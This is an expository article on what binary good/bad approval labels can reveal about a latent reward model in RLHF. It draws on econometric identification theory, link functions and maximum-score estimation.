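# What binary approval labels can and cannot identify about an underlying reward

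## What do good/bad labels record?

A binary approval label is a rater's mark of "good" or "bad" on a single response from a language model. Developers collect these labels in bulk and use them to adjust a model that has already learned to predict text. This is a form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a family of methods in which a model learns from people's judgments of its output instead of from a formula for success written in advance. Most of these methods treat each judgment as evidence about a hidden number, the reward, which represents how good the response is. Econometricians faced the same problem long before language models existed, because they try to infer people's preferences from yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a commuter takes the bus.

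PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models, contains the prompt "Do you know who the South African president is?" One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another answered that the president was Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update, and advised the user to check a recent source. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use this pair to illustrate a comparison, in which the rater saw both answers and preferred the one naming Ramaphosa. For an unpaired label, a rater would see only the prompt and the Ramaphosa answer, and mark the answer good or bad. The dataset would record the prompt, the response and one bit for the label, but not how close the decision was.

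Good/bad labels come from several sources. Paid annotators produce some, and users of chat products produce others by clicking a thumb up or down. Companies can also derive them from business records. Contextual AI, a company that trains language models, gives the example of marking a customer interaction desirable if a sale followed and undesirable if none did. Another language model can also assign the labels, and Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, points out that the preferences then come from whatever did the labelling rather than from a sample of people. Researchers sometimes make unpaired labels out of comparisons, as Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues did in *KTO* (2024) by splitting each pair into one good example and one bad one, so that "good" means only that the response was preferred to the other one in its pair.

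Good/bad labels are attractive because, according to Ethayarajh and colleagues, they are more abundant than comparisons and cheaper and faster to collect. A comparison needs two responses to the same prompt and a rater willing to read both, whereas ordinary use of a product rarely yields more than one response per prompt. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) notes that the good and bad examples in thumbs-up and thumbs-down data need not share any prompts.

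*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) observes that feedback on one response in isolation has no grounding, which makes it hard for the rater to stay consistent. In a comparison, the rater can judge each response against the other, but a rater who sees only one response has to supply a standard that nobody else can see.

### The threshold-crossing model

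The standard model of such a judgement makes the yardstick explicit. Let r(x,y) be the reward of response y to prompt x. A rater labels the response "good" when

r(x,y) + s·e ≥ t

and "bad" otherwise. The reward r is latent: nobody observes it, and the model assumes that the rater's judgement reflects it. The threshold t is the level of reward above which the rater says "good". It may differ from rater to rater, from prompt to prompt, or from one week to the next. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025), which builds a prompt-dependent threshold into a reward model, gives the example of a factual question that demands precision. Raters will reject a slightly flawed answer there, and tolerate the same size of flaw in a piece of creative writing.

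The remaining term, s·e, is noise. The factor e is a random draw on a standard scale, and s, the noise scale, sets how large the noise is relative to differences in reward. Noise includes anything that makes the same response get different labels on different occasions, such as a lapse of attention, a misreading, or a change of mood. When an analyst pools labels from many people without recording who gave which, differences in their tastes also become part of the noise.

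Rearranging the inequality shows that the rater says "good" whenever e is at least −(r − t)/s. If the noise is symmetric around zero, the probability of that event is

P(good) = F((r(x,y) − t)/s)

where F(z) is the probability that e falls below z. F is the link function, the curve that turns the distance between reward and threshold into a probability of approval. Two choices dominate in practice. One is the logistic curve, F(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), and the other is the cumulative normal curve, which has a similar S shape and thinner tails.

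Raters approve a response half the time if its reward equals the threshold. With a logistic link and s = 1, they approve a response one unit above the threshold 73 percent of the time, and a response three units above it 95 percent of the time. Raising s to 2 makes the raters noisier, which moves approval rates towards one half. They then approve the response one unit above the threshold only 62 percent of the time, although its reward has not changed.

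The model comes from random utility theory, in which a person picks the option with the highest utility, but an observer can see only part of that utility. The economist Daniel McFadden recalls in ACCESS Magazine that he drew on ideas from Thurstone, Marschak and Luce to build a version that researchers could apply to data. In McFadden's account, the randomness comes from differences in taste across the population. The attributes of the alternatives set a tipping point in the distribution of tastes, and people on opposite sides of it choose differently. The probability of a choice is the share of people on the side that makes that choice.

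The model does not specify what the reward r consists of. It is simply the number that the rater's judgement tracks. If raters approve of a confident tone, then tone is part of r. If the label is "a sale followed", then r is closer to the customer's inclination to buy than to the quality of the answer. Even a developer who recovered r perfectly would still have to decide whether it is what they ought to want.

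### Identification

Suppose an analyst has a very large number of labels on three responses to one prompt and knows that the link is logistic. Response A is approved 73 percent of the time, B 50 percent and C 27 percent. Here are three candidate sets of rewards.

| | Baseline | Shifted | Stretched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward of A | 3 | 13 | 6 |
| Reward of B | 2 | 12 | 4 |
| Reward of C | 1 | 11 | 2 |
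| Threshold t | 2 | 12 | 4 |
| Noise scale s | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Predicted approval of A, B, C | 73%, 50%, 27% | 73%, 50%, 27% | 73%, 50%, 27% |

The baseline and shifted columns have different rewards and thresholds but the same predicted approval rates, because the formula uses only the distance between reward and threshold. The stretched column doubles both this distance and the noise, which leaves the rates unchanged.

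Explanations that predict exactly the same data are observationally equivalent. A quantity is identified when the distribution of the data and the model's assumptions together determine it uniquely. Lewbel (2018), in *The Identification Zoo*, asks, roughly, whether we would know the quantity if we knew the whole population from which the data come. Even with that knowledge, the threshold in the table could be 2, 12, 4 or another value, so it is not identified.

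This problem is separate from estimation, which concerns what an analyst can learn from a finite sample. The estimated approval rate for response B has a standard error of 5 percentage points with 100 independent labels and half a point with 10,000. But more labels don't help an analyst choose between a threshold of 2 and a threshold of 12, since both predict the same approval rate for B. This is why Lewbel holds that the study of identification logically comes before estimation, because if a quantity is not identified, no estimator can be relied on to converge to its true value as the data grow.

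A model may leave its parameters open and still determine something useful about them. Dufour and Hsiao (2008), in *identification*, an entry in the New Palgrave dictionary of economics, define a function of the parameters as identifiable if it has the same value in all observationally equivalent explanations. The table contains two examples. In every column A has a higher reward than B, and B a higher reward than C. In every column, too, the gap between A and B equals the gap between B and C. (The second of these depends on knowing the link function in a way that the first does not.)

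The pattern in the table holds for any explanation. If we multiply the rewards, threshold and noise scale by a positive number b, then add a constant a to the rewards and threshold, the distance becomes b·(r − t) and the noise scale becomes b·s, so their ratio does not change. This change of the rewards' zero point and unit, from r to a + b·r, is an affine transformation, like converting Celsius to Fahrenheit.

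Analysts usually pick one of a set of equivalent explanations by convention and report that. *When "Normalization Without Loss of Generality" Loses Generality* (Gao, 2026) defines such a convention, called a normalisation, as a rule that selects exactly one member from each class of equivalent explanations. For approval labels, the usual rule sets the threshold to 0 and the noise scale to 1. Each column of the table then gives the same rewards: 1 for A, 0 for B and −1 for C. These rewards are sound if read as distances from the raters' threshold, measured in units of the raters' noise.

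Gao proves that a normalisation in this sense cannot change what the data reveal about any quantity defined before it was imposed. Readers go wrong when they take "identified under a normalisation" to mean "identified". This is easy to do with percentages, which depend on where the scale puts zero. A day that warms from 1°C to 11°C becomes 1,000 percent hotter in Celsius, 53 percent hotter in Fahrenheit and 3.6 percent hotter in kelvins. Similarly, response A is 50 percent better than B in the baseline column and 8 percent better in the shifted one, so neither figure is a fact about the responses.

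Some convenient choices are more than normalisations, however. Using a logistic link when the true noise is normal changes the shape of the curve, and no change of zero point or unit can undo that. Gao therefore treats the choice between the two links as a substantive assumption that needs defending.

### Comparisons and the training target

Most work on RLHF starts from comparisons and interprets them with the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. For two responses y₁ and y₂ to the same prompt,

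P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂))

where σ is the logistic function given above. Rawat notes that this is a binary logit, the workhorse of discrete-choice econometrics. It is also a close relative of the threshold-crossing model: the rival's reward has taken the place of the threshold, and the noise scale is fixed at 1.

Whatever kind of label the reward comes from, developers then want a model that earns more of it. Let the policy π(y|x) be the probability that the model gives response y to prompt x, and let the reference policy π_ref be the model as it stood before preference training. The usual target is to choose π to maximise

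E[r(x,y)] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average reward of the policy's responses. The second is a penalty, with weight β, on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the reference. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's own responses. Liu and colleagues explain that a policy trained without the penalty may drift far from where it began and exploit weaknesses in an imperfect reward model.

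This problem has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities for prompt x sum to 1. Solving the formula for r and substituting the result into the target shows why the formula is right. For each prompt, the target becomes β·log Z(x) − β·KL(π ‖ π*). The policy doesn't affect the first term, and the divergence in the second is zero only when π and π* are the same. In practice, language model training approximates the solution instead of computing it directly, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, a calculation that *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls formidable when there are many responses.

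Rawat considers a machine that an operator can keep or replace. Keeping it has reward 1 and replacing it has reward −0.5, the reference policy keeps it 60 percent of the time, and β is 0.5. The weight on keeping is 0.6·exp(2), or about 4.43, and the weight on replacing is 0.4·exp(−1), or about 0.15. Dividing each by their sum gives a policy that keeps the machine 96.8 percent of the time. Adding 10 to both rewards multiplies both weights by the same factor, which cancels in the division, so the policy stays at 96.8 percent. Doubling both rewards with β held fixed raises that to 99.8 percent.

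### Order, gaps and level

How much the ambiguity in the labels matters depends on how the reward will be used. A developer who samples several responses to a prompt and shows the user the one with the highest reward needs only the order of the responses. Any monotone transformation of the reward, which keeps the order but may change the gaps, leads to the same choice. Economists are used to working with only an order. Lewbel observes that a shopper's purchases can reveal which bundles of goods the shopper prefers, but not how happy any bundle makes the shopper.

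Penalised training uses the size of the gaps between rewards, since the ratio of two responses' probabilities depends on the difference in their rewards divided by β. The gaps also matter for any choice that involves average rewards. Suppose one policy always gives response B, and another gives A half the time and C half the time. With the baseline rewards of 3, 2 and 1 for A, B and C, both policies average 2. With rewards of 10, 2 and 1, which put the responses in the same order, the first policy still averages 2 but the second averages 5.5.

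Other decisions depend on the absolute level of reward. A system that picks the best of four answers has to know when all four are bad so that it can reject them. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* adds "none of these" to the rater's options and measures every reward relative to that option. Approval labels also carry some information about the absolute level. Under the threshold-crossing model with symmetric noise, a response approved more than half the time is above the threshold. However, the labels do not identify how demanding the threshold is, because strict raters judging excellent answers and lenient raters judging mediocre ones can both produce an 80 percent approval rate.

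## What can be recovered if the form of the noise is known?

In the easiest case for an analyst, every rater applies the same threshold t to every prompt, the noise has the same scale s throughout, and the analyst knows the link function F. In practice, thresholds vary and analysts usually have to guess the link. But if approval labels cannot identify something in the easiest case, they cannot identify it under weaker assumptions either, because dropping an assumption can only add to the explanations that fit the data.

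### Inverting the link

The link function rises steadily from 0 to 1, so each approval probability strictly between 0 and 1 corresponds to exactly one distance between reward and threshold. Running the curve backwards recovers that distance:

(r(x,y) − t)/s = F⁻¹(P(good))

For the logistic link, F⁻¹(p) is log(p/(1 − p)), the natural logarithm of the odds of approval. A response with 90 percent approval has odds of 9 to 1, so its reward is log(9) ≈ 2.20 noise units above the threshold, where one noise unit is s.

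The calculation works for every response to every prompt. Suppose raters approve an answer to a chemistry question 90 percent of the time and a limerick 75 percent of the time. The limerick's odds are 3 to 1, which puts it 1.10 noise units above the threshold, half as far as the chemistry answer. Both distances start from the same threshold, so the analyst can compare two responses that no rater would ever see side by side. (If raters hold chemistry answers to a higher standard than limericks, this comparison fails, although comparisons between two answers to the same chemistry question may survive.)

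Recovering a response's distance from the threshold depends on raters being noisy. If the noise scale s were zero, raters would always approve responses above the threshold and reject those below it, so the labels would show only which side each response is on. With noise, raters reject a response just above the threshold more often than one far above it, so the analyst can turn the rejection rate into a distance. The size of that distance depends on the assumed shape of the noise, which is why the link matters so much.

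Most responses have only one label, so the analyst has to estimate approval probabilities with a model that pools similar responses. Inverting the link also magnifies errors when the approval probability is near 0 or 1. With 1,000 independent labels on one response and a logistic link, the standard error of the recovered distance is about 0.06 noise units at 50 percent approval and 0.32 at 99 percent. If all 1,000 labels are "good", the estimate is infinite.

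### What the inversion leaves open

Inverting the link gives (r − t)/s, but it doesn't give r. Replacing r by a + b·r, t by a + b·t and s by b·s, with b positive, gives

((a + b·r) − (a + b·t)) / (b·s) = b·(r − t) / (b·s) = (r − t)/s

so no approval probability changes.

When the form of the noise is known, the labels determine the rewards up to two unknown numbers, a shift a and a scale b, however many responses the data cover. Suppose that one explanation has rewards r, threshold t and noise scale s, and that a second, with r′, t′ and s′, predicts the same approval probabilities. Inverting the link gives (r′ − t′)/s′ = (r − t)/s for every response. Rearranging gives r′ = a + b·r, with b = s′/s and a = t′ − b·t.

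Long (1997), in *Binary Outcomes*, lists three assumptions that identify the standard model: the threshold is zero, the noise averages zero, and the noise has a fixed variance. Long calls them arbitrary because no data could test them. The threshold and the average noise need separate assumptions because changing either can have the same effect on the labels. Raters who require a reward of 2 and judge without bias produce the same labels as raters who require 3 and overrate every response by 1. The same problem arises in reward models for language models. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves that comparisons alone determine neither the level nor the scale of the reward if the model also has to learn the size of the noise.

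### Which quantities the labels determine

Gao gives a general method for working out what such an ambiguity affects. Two explanations, each a set of values for the unknowns, are equivalent if a reversible transformation turns one into the other and preserves the whole model, including its assumptions. This sorts all the explanations into classes that do not overlap. For approval labels with a known link, each class contains the explanations that differ only in the choice of a and b.

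This definition is stricter than observational equivalence. An explanation with normal noise might predict the same approval rates as one with logistic noise, but an analyst who has assumed logistic noise has ruled out the explanation with normal noise. Gao uses the stricter definition because a normalisation should not change the model.

Gao then proves a lemma that if a quantity varies within some class, there are true values of the unknowns for which the data don't determine it uniquely. Two explanations in the class that give the quantity different values still generate the same data, so any procedure that calculates it from the data gives the same answer for both and must be wrong about at least one. A quantity can therefore be identified only if it is constant within every class. This condition isn't sufficient in general, because a model can have other sources of ambiguity, but it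 is sufficient here because all the explanations that fit a given set of approval probabilities belong to a single class.

An analyst can therefore check any quantity by applying the transformation and seeing whether its value changes.

| Quantity | Value after the transformation | Do the labels determine it? |
|---|---|---|
| Approval probability | Unchanged | Yes |
| Order of two responses | Unchanged | Yes |
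| Ratio of two reward gaps | Unchanged | Yes |
| Marginal effect of a feature on approval | Unchanged | Yes |
| Reward level, r | a + b·r | No |
| Raw gap, r₁ − r₂ | b·(r₁ − r₂) | No |
| Percentage improvement, (r₁ − r₂)/r₂ | b·(r₁ − r₂)/(a + b·r₂) | No |

The labels also determine which of two policies has the higher average reward. The transformation turns each average m into a + b·m, and since b is positive, the higher average stays higher. The size of the difference depends on b.

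The marginal effects come from Gao's binary-choice example, in which the reward is a weighted sum of observed features. Suppose that each source an answer cites adds 0.4 to its reward, that each extra hundred words subtracts 0.1, and that s = 1 with a logistic link. One citation then offsets 400 words in every equivalent explanation. The marginal effect of a citation on approval is the citation's weight times the slope of the link curve. For a response at the threshold, this is 0.4 × 0.25, or 10 percentage points per citation. For a response with 95 percent approval, where the curve is flatter, it is about 2 points. Doubling the rewards, threshold and noise scale doubles the weight to 0.8 and halves the slope, so neither effect changes.

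Percentage improvements are the least trustworthy because the rewards recovered from approval labels have no equivalent of temperature's absolute zero. In the earlier table of responses A, B and C, setting the threshold to 0 makes B's reward 0, so A's percentage improvement over B is undefined. Subtracting 4 from the baseline rewards and threshold gives A a reward of −1 and B a reward of −2, so A's percentage improvement is −50 percent, even though A is still the better response. A claim that training raised the average reward by 20 percent is therefore uninformative without a meaningful zero point.

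The raw gap between two rewards is unaffected by a shift, which cancels in the subtraction, but it still depends on the scale. Comparing gaps across two datasets can therefore mislead if an analyst has set the noise scale to 1 separately in each. *Identification and Decompositions in Probit and Logit Models* (Choe, Jung and Oaxaca, 2017) gives an example. In an experiment, 103 men and 89 women chose between a secure typing job and a risky one that paid more for typing but included spells of unemployment. About 75 percent of the men and 60 percent of the women chose the risky job. With the noise scale set to 1 for each sex, the estimated weight on extra expected earnings was 3.07 for men and 1.20 for women, as if men cared far more about money.

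In the theory behind the experiment, however, utility is measured in units of earnings, so the true weight is 1 for everybody. Under that restriction, the two estimates give noise scales of 0.33 for men and 0.83 for women. Differences in noise then account for about 85 percent of the gap in choices, and differences in risk aversion for about 1 percent. The samples were small, and Choe and colleagues could not reject the hypothesis that men and women had the same parameters, so this is weak evidence about the sexes, but it illustrates the mechanism well. If a developer fits one reward model to experts' labels and another to crowd workers' labels, and the rewards fitted to the experts' labels are twice as spread out, the experts may see bigger differences between responses or may be less noisy.

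### Choosing a link is an assumption

The analysis so far assumes that the link is known. The logistic and normal links differ by more than a normalisation, and inverting both shows the difference. The table below gives the distance from the threshold recovered under each link, in that link's own noise units. It also includes the Cauchy link, which has much heavier tails, from *On the Predictive Properties of Binary Link Functions* (Gündüz and Fokoué, 2015).

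| Approval rate | Logistic | Normal | Cauchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.28 | 3.08 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 2.33 | 31.8 |
| Distance at 99% divided by distance at 90% | 2.09 | 1.82 | 10.3 |

The last row differs between columns, even between the logistic and normal links, so the links differ by more than a change of zero point and unit, which would preserve ratios of gaps. The differences come from the tails of the noise. When the tails are heavy, raters sometimes make very large errors and reject even an excellent response, so a response must be very far above the threshold to reach 99 percent approval.

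The choice of link can reverse which of two policies is better. Suppose one policy always gives a response with 90 percent approval, and another gives a response with 99 percent approval half the time and one with 50 percent approval the other half. Under the logistic link, the first policy has an average reward of 2.20 and the second 2.30, so the second is better. Under the normal link, the same approval rates give averages of 1.28 and 1.16, so the first is better.

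Methods for training language models on preferences typically fix the link in advance. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, warns that a wrong link can bias the inferred rewards and misalign the policy trained on them. The econometricians Horowitz and Savin, in *Binary response models*, likewise call knowing the functional form a "restrictive and unrealistic assumption".

Approval rates can't identify the link if each response can have any reward. For any rates strictly between 0 and 1, the analyst can pick any of the three links, set each response's reward to t + s·F⁻¹(p), where p is its approval rate, and reproduce the rates exactly. For the same reason, no set of such rates could be evidence against the threshold-crossing model itself.

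An analyst can tell links apart from the data only by restricting the form of the reward. Suppose that every citation adds the same amount to the reward, and that approval is 50 percent with no citations and 90 percent with one. For two citations, the logistic link predicts 98.8 percent approval and the normal link 99.5 percent. Even if the first two rates were known exactly, making this difference twice its standard error would take about 1,000 labels on answers with two citations. The conclusion would also depend on the assumption that each citation adds the same amount. If the second adds about three quarters as much as the first, the normal link predicts 98.8 percent too.

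The two links can be just as hard to tell apart in real data. Long fitted both to data on whether 753 married women were in paid work, using seven characteristics such as age and number of young children. A standard measure of misfit was 905.27 for the logistic link and 905.39 for the normal one. Most of the logistic weights were about 1.7 times as large as the normal ones, which is mostly a difference in units. Dividing the logistic distances in the table by 1.7 gives 1.29 at 90 percent approval, compared with 1.28 for the normal link. At 99 percent it gives 2.70, compared with 2.33, so changing the units makes the two links nearly agree for middling responses but not for the best ones.

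Gündüz and Fokoué argue that the logistic and normal links are equivalent for prediction, and prove that both classify every case the same way when the rule is to predict the more likely outcome. This is much less reassuring for someone who wants to recover rewards than for someone who wants to predict labels, because the rule ignores how far a response's approval probability is from 50 percent. Gündüz and Fokoué also found sharper differences between links as the number of predictors grew. Formal tests for choosing between the logistic and normal links exist, but Giles (2016), in *choosing between logit and probit models*, describes them as only modestly effective and says that they need relatively large samples.

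A link can fit the data well and still be wrong. Gündüz and Fokoué quote the mathematician William Feller's complaint about researchers who came to believe in a law of logistic growth after fitting logistic curves to the growth of human populations, bacterial colonies and railways. Feller pointed out that normal and Cauchy curves could fit the same data as well or better. This mistake is even easier to make with reward models, because a large neural network can adjust its rewards to suit almost any link. Accurate predictions of approval are therefore only weak evidence that the gaps between its rewards are right.

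## What survives if the form of the noise is unknown?

An analyst who trusts neither the logistic nor the normal link can assume only some general property of the noise. As before, suppose that the analyst knows every approval probability exactly, so that a shortage of labels is not the problem. If the link is unknown, the labels no longer identify the gaps between rewards. If the noise can differ from response to response, they don't identify the order either. If the analyst assumes only that the noise averages zero, the labels carry no information about the reward at all. Assumptions about the reward itself can recover some of what is lost.

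### An unknown link

Suppose the noise has the same distribution for every response, but the analyst doesn't know what it is. With the threshold set to 0 and the noise scale to 1, P(good) = F(r), where F could be any continuous, increasing curve from 0 to 1.

Now take any continuous, strictly increasing function g that covers the whole number line. Replace each reward r by g(r), and replace F by the curve that first undoes g and then applies F. The predicted approval probability becomes

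F(g⁻¹(g(r))) = F(r)

which is what it was before. The new curve also rises steadily from 0 to 1, so it is a legitimate link, and no approval data could separate the two explanations.

The order of the responses survives. If rewards r with link F and rewards r′ with link F′ both fit the data, then F′(r′) = F(r) for every response. So r′ = F′⁻¹(F(r)), which is an increasing function of r, and r and r′ therefore rank the responses identically.

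For example, suppose raters approve three responses 95, 88 and 50 percent of the time. Under a logistic link, their rewards are about 3, 2 and 0. Cubing these rewards gives 27, 8 and 0, which fit the data equally well if the noise is the cube of logistic noise, so that raters mostly make tiny errors and occasionally make enormous ones. Cubing changes the gaps between rewards, which can reverse which of two policies has the higher average reward, just as switching between the logistic and normal links can.

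Some policies can be compared using only the order of the responses. If policy A is at least as likely as policy B to produce a response above every given approval rate, then A's average reward is at least as high as B's under every increasing transformation. For example, a policy that gives a response with 95 percent approval half the time and one with 88 percent approval otherwise is better than a policy that always gives the response with 88 percent approval.

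The order of the responses doesn't locate the threshold, because raters might err towards leniency and approve a response exactly at the threshold, say, 70 percent of the time. If the noise has a median of zero, F(0) is one half, so a response with more than 50 percent approval must lie above the threshold. If the noise is also symmetric, a response with 90 percent approval lies as far above the threshold as one with 10 percent approval lies below it.

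### Noise that differs between responses

Raters are probably more erratic about some responses than others. They can check a date in seconds, but two careful people may form opposite impressions of a long legal memo. So suppose the noise distribution can vary in any way between responses, as long as its median is always zero. A rater is then as likely to overrate a given response as to underrate it.

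Under this assumption, raters approve a response more than half the time if its reward is above the threshold and less than half the time if it is below. The dividing line is one half only because the assumption concerns the median. Khan, Komarova and Nekipelov (2026), in *Random Set Quantile Estimation of Partially Identified Discrete Response Models*, state the condition for any known quantile. If errors pushed the rater's judgement upwards only 40 percent of the time, the dividing line would be 40 percent approval.

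The labels identify only which side of the threshold a response's reward is on. Suppose one response lies 1 unit above the threshold and has logistic noise of scale 0.45, while another lies 2 units above and has noise of scale 5. Raters approve the first 90 percent of the time and the second 60 percent, although the second has the higher reward. Any positive distance can produce 90 percent approval with a suitable noise scale. An analyst can still conclude that a response with 60 percent approval has a higher reward than one with 40 percent, since they are on opposite sides of the threshold, but can't rank two responses on the same side.

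Even this much requires the approval probability to differ from one half whenever the reward differs from the threshold. If a rater's error were either +2 or −2 with equal probability, raters would approve every response whose reward is within 2 units of the threshold exactly half the time. Zero would be a median of this noise, but so would every other number between −2 and 2.

### Noise that only averages zero

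Assuming that errors have a mean of zero does not help identify the reward from good/bad labels, though it sounds about as mild as assuming a median of zero. The same assumption would be enough if raters gave numerical scores, because the average of many scores for a response would approach its reward.

Suppose response A is 1 unit below the threshold. Its noise is +1.5 with probability 0.8 and −6 with probability 0.2, so the noise averages 0.8 × 1.5 − 0.2 × 6 = 0. The rater perceives A as half a unit above the threshold 80% of the time, and so approves it. A might be a fluent answer with a hard-to-spot error, which most raters slightly overrate and the few who find the error mark down severely.

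Response B lies 1 unit above the threshold and has the opposite noise, −1.5 with probability 0.8 and +6 with probability 0.2. Raters approve it only when the noise is +6, so B gets 20 percent approval and A gets 80 percent, although B's reward is 2 units higher.

The same trick works for any response. Let d be its distance above the threshold, negative if it lies below, and let p be its approval probability, anywhere strictly between 0 and 1. Give it noise of +h with probability p and −h·p/(1 − p) with probability 1 − p. This noise averages zero whatever h is. If h is large enough, the positive error always lifts the response over the threshold and the negative one always drops it below, so raters approve it with probability p. Since d was arbitrary, the approval rate is compatible with every possible reward. (Spreading each error over a small range makes the noise continuous without changing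 the argument.)

The econometrician Charles Manski proved in 1988 that the mean assumption has no identifying power in the threshold-crossing model. The mean of the noise depends on the size of rare, extreme errors, which yes-or-no labels don't record. The median depends only on how often errors go each way, which is much closer to what the labels do record.

### Rewards built from features

So far we have allowed each response to have any reward. Suppose instead that the reward is a weighted sum of measured features, such as the number of citations and the length of the answer. A few weights then determine every response's reward, so we can learn much more from which side of the threshold each response falls on.

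Keep the earlier weights for citations and length, so that

r − t = 1 + 0.4·(citations) − 0.1·(hundreds of words)

and suppose that the noise has median zero but is otherwise unknown. Among answers with no citations, raters approve most of those shorter than 1,000 words and reject most of those longer. With one citation the switch comes at 1,400 words, and with two at 1,800. The analyst can therefore read off that a citation offsets 400 words without knowing the link, even if raters are far more erratic about long answers than short ones.

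As with a known link, the labels identify the weights only up to scale. All the rewards are therefore known up to a common multiple, which gives their order and the ratios of the gaps between them, not just which side of the threshold each is on. Assuming only that the noise has mean zero is still not enough, even with a linear reward, because the construction above can fit any distance for any response.

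The example relies on word count varying almost continuously, affecting the reward, and ranging widely enough at every number of citations to move an answer across the threshold. If no uncited answer were longer than 800 words, raters would approve most uncited answers at every observed length, and the analyst would learn only that the switch to mostly disapproving them comes somewhere beyond 800 words.

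Chen, Gao and Wen (2025), in *ReLU-Based and DNN-Based Generalized Maximum Score Estimators*, give two versions of the condition that guarantees a unique answer. One requires the features to vary in every direction around a point on the threshold. The other requires one feature that can take any value whatever the values of the others, some of which may then be discrete. *Maximum score and non-smooth M-estimators with multiway dependence* (2026) adds that a feature with a wide range is enough only if the probability of approval also differs from one half wherever the true weights and a rival set of weights put an item on opposite sides of the threshold. A unique median for the noise ensures this.

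Blevins (2015) explains in *Non-Standard Rates of Convergence* that if the features are too limited, the labels may narrow the weights only to a range. Suppose every answer in the example has 600, 1,200 or 1,800 words. The label switches somewhere between 600 and 1,200 words for uncited answers, and between 1,200 and 1,800 for answers with one citation. A citation could therefore be worth anywhere from almost nothing to almost 1,200 words.

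### Estimating the weights

Manski had already proposed a way to estimate the weights, called maximum score, in papers of 1975 and 1985. It chooses the weights that put as many responses as possible on the side of the threshold that matches their labels. With good coded as 1 and bad as 0, this means maximising the sum of

(label − ½) · 1{predicted reward is above the threshold}

where 1{·} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. On average, a response with 80 percent approval contributes 0.3 if the weights place it above the threshold and nothing if they place it below. One with 20 percent approval contributes −0.3 above and nothing below. The true weights collect all the positive contributions and none of the negative ones, so no other weights can do better on average.

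An analyst must fix the scale of the weights by convention, either by setting the length of the weight vector to 1 or by setting one weight to 1 or −1. Gao prefers to fix the vector's length, because fixing a single weight assumes that its feature matters, and distorts distances between weight vectors when that feature's true weight is close to zero.

Maximum score converges slowly. Its error shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/3), where n is the number of labels, so halving the error takes eight times as many labels. With most statistical methods, the error shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/2), and halving it takes only four times as many.

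Convergence is slow because the method relies on responses near the threshold. Suppose an analyst moves the weights a small distance δ from their true values. The fraction of responses that change sides is proportional to δ, and their probability of approval is within about δ of one half, so the average score falls by about δ². Random variation in the labels of those responses shifts the average score by about √(δ/n). The analyst can't detect the mistake until δ² exceeds √(δ/n), which happens once δ exceeds about n^(−1/3).

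*A Smoothed Maximum Score Estimator for the Binary Response Model* (Horowitz, 1992) replaces the abrupt jump at the threshold with a smooth curve. If the distribution of the noise is smooth enough, the error shrinks at least as fast as n^(−2/5), and stronger smoothness assumptions can bring the rate arbitrarily close to n^(−1/2). No method can achieve a faster rate under the same assumptions. Horowitz's estimate is approximately normally distributed in large samples, which allows ordinary confidence intervals.

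A convergence rate of n^(−1/2) requires a stronger assumption about how the noise relates to the features. One such assumption is that responses with equal rewards have equal approval rates. Manski found in 1988 that this identifies the weights on the features up to scale and sign, again provided that the features vary enough. The sign is not identified because the assumption allows approval to fall as reward rises. If the noise has the same distribution for every response, approval must rise with reward, which identifies the sign. The constant remains unidentified without a further assumption, such as that the noise has a median of zero.

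In 1983 Stephen Cosslett proposed choosing the weights and the link together. For each candidate set of weights, the analyst finds the rising curve that makes the observed labels most probable, then keeps the weights whose curve gives the labels the highest probability. Kallus adapted this idea to training language models on comparisons, but warns that the objective can be a rough function of the model's parameters, which makes it hard to maximise.

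Klein and Spady (1993), in *An Efficient Semiparametric Estimator for Binary Response Models*, instead estimate the approval curve for each candidate reward by smoothing the labels of responses with similar predicted rewards. The error shrinks like n^(−1/2), and in large samples no regular method that leaves the link open is more precise. Their simulations suggest that when the reward really is a weighted sum, not knowing the true link may reduce precision only modestly.

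| Method | Main assumption about approval | Error shrinks like | Labels needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum score | Noise has median zero for every response | n^(−1/3) | 8 times as many |
| Smoothed maximum score | Median zero, and a smooth noise distribution | Between n^(−2/5) and n^(−1/2) | Between 4 and 5.7 times as many |
| Spady and Klein | Approval depends on features only through the reward | n^(−1/2) | 4 times as many |

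Developers rarely use any of these. They fit a logistic link whether or not it is correct. *Root-n Asymptotically Normal Maximum Score Estimation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) identifies conditions under which this still recovers the relative weights. The probability of approval must depend on the features only through the reward, and it must cross one half at the threshold. The features must also follow a particular kind of distribution, of which the multivariate normal is the best-known example. Under such a distribution, if responses with the same true reward are scored with a different set of weights, their scores average to a multiple of that reward, with some scatter around it. The logistic criterion penalises this scatter, so the best-fitting weights are a multiple of the true ones.

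The same paper reports simulations with two features and logistic noise. With 1,000 labels and normally distributed features, maximum score typically missed the direction of the weights by 14 degrees. A fit that used the normal link, which was wrong here, missed by about 5 degrees. This is a mild test, since the features satisfied the condition by design and the logistic and normal curves nearly coincide after a change of units.

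Discrete features cause a subtler problem for maximum score. Suppose the earlier example, with answers of 600, 1,200 or 1,800 words, also includes some answers with two citations. Those with 1,800 words lie exactly on the threshold, so raters approve them half the time. An analyst who knew this could conclude that a citation is worth between 300 and 600 words. But maximum score gives no weight to a response with 50 percent approval, and in any sample the observed rate will be slightly above or below one half. If it is above, the best-scoring values run from 300 to 1,200 words per citation, and if it is below, they run from 0 to 600. More labels don't stop the estimate from jumping between these ranges.

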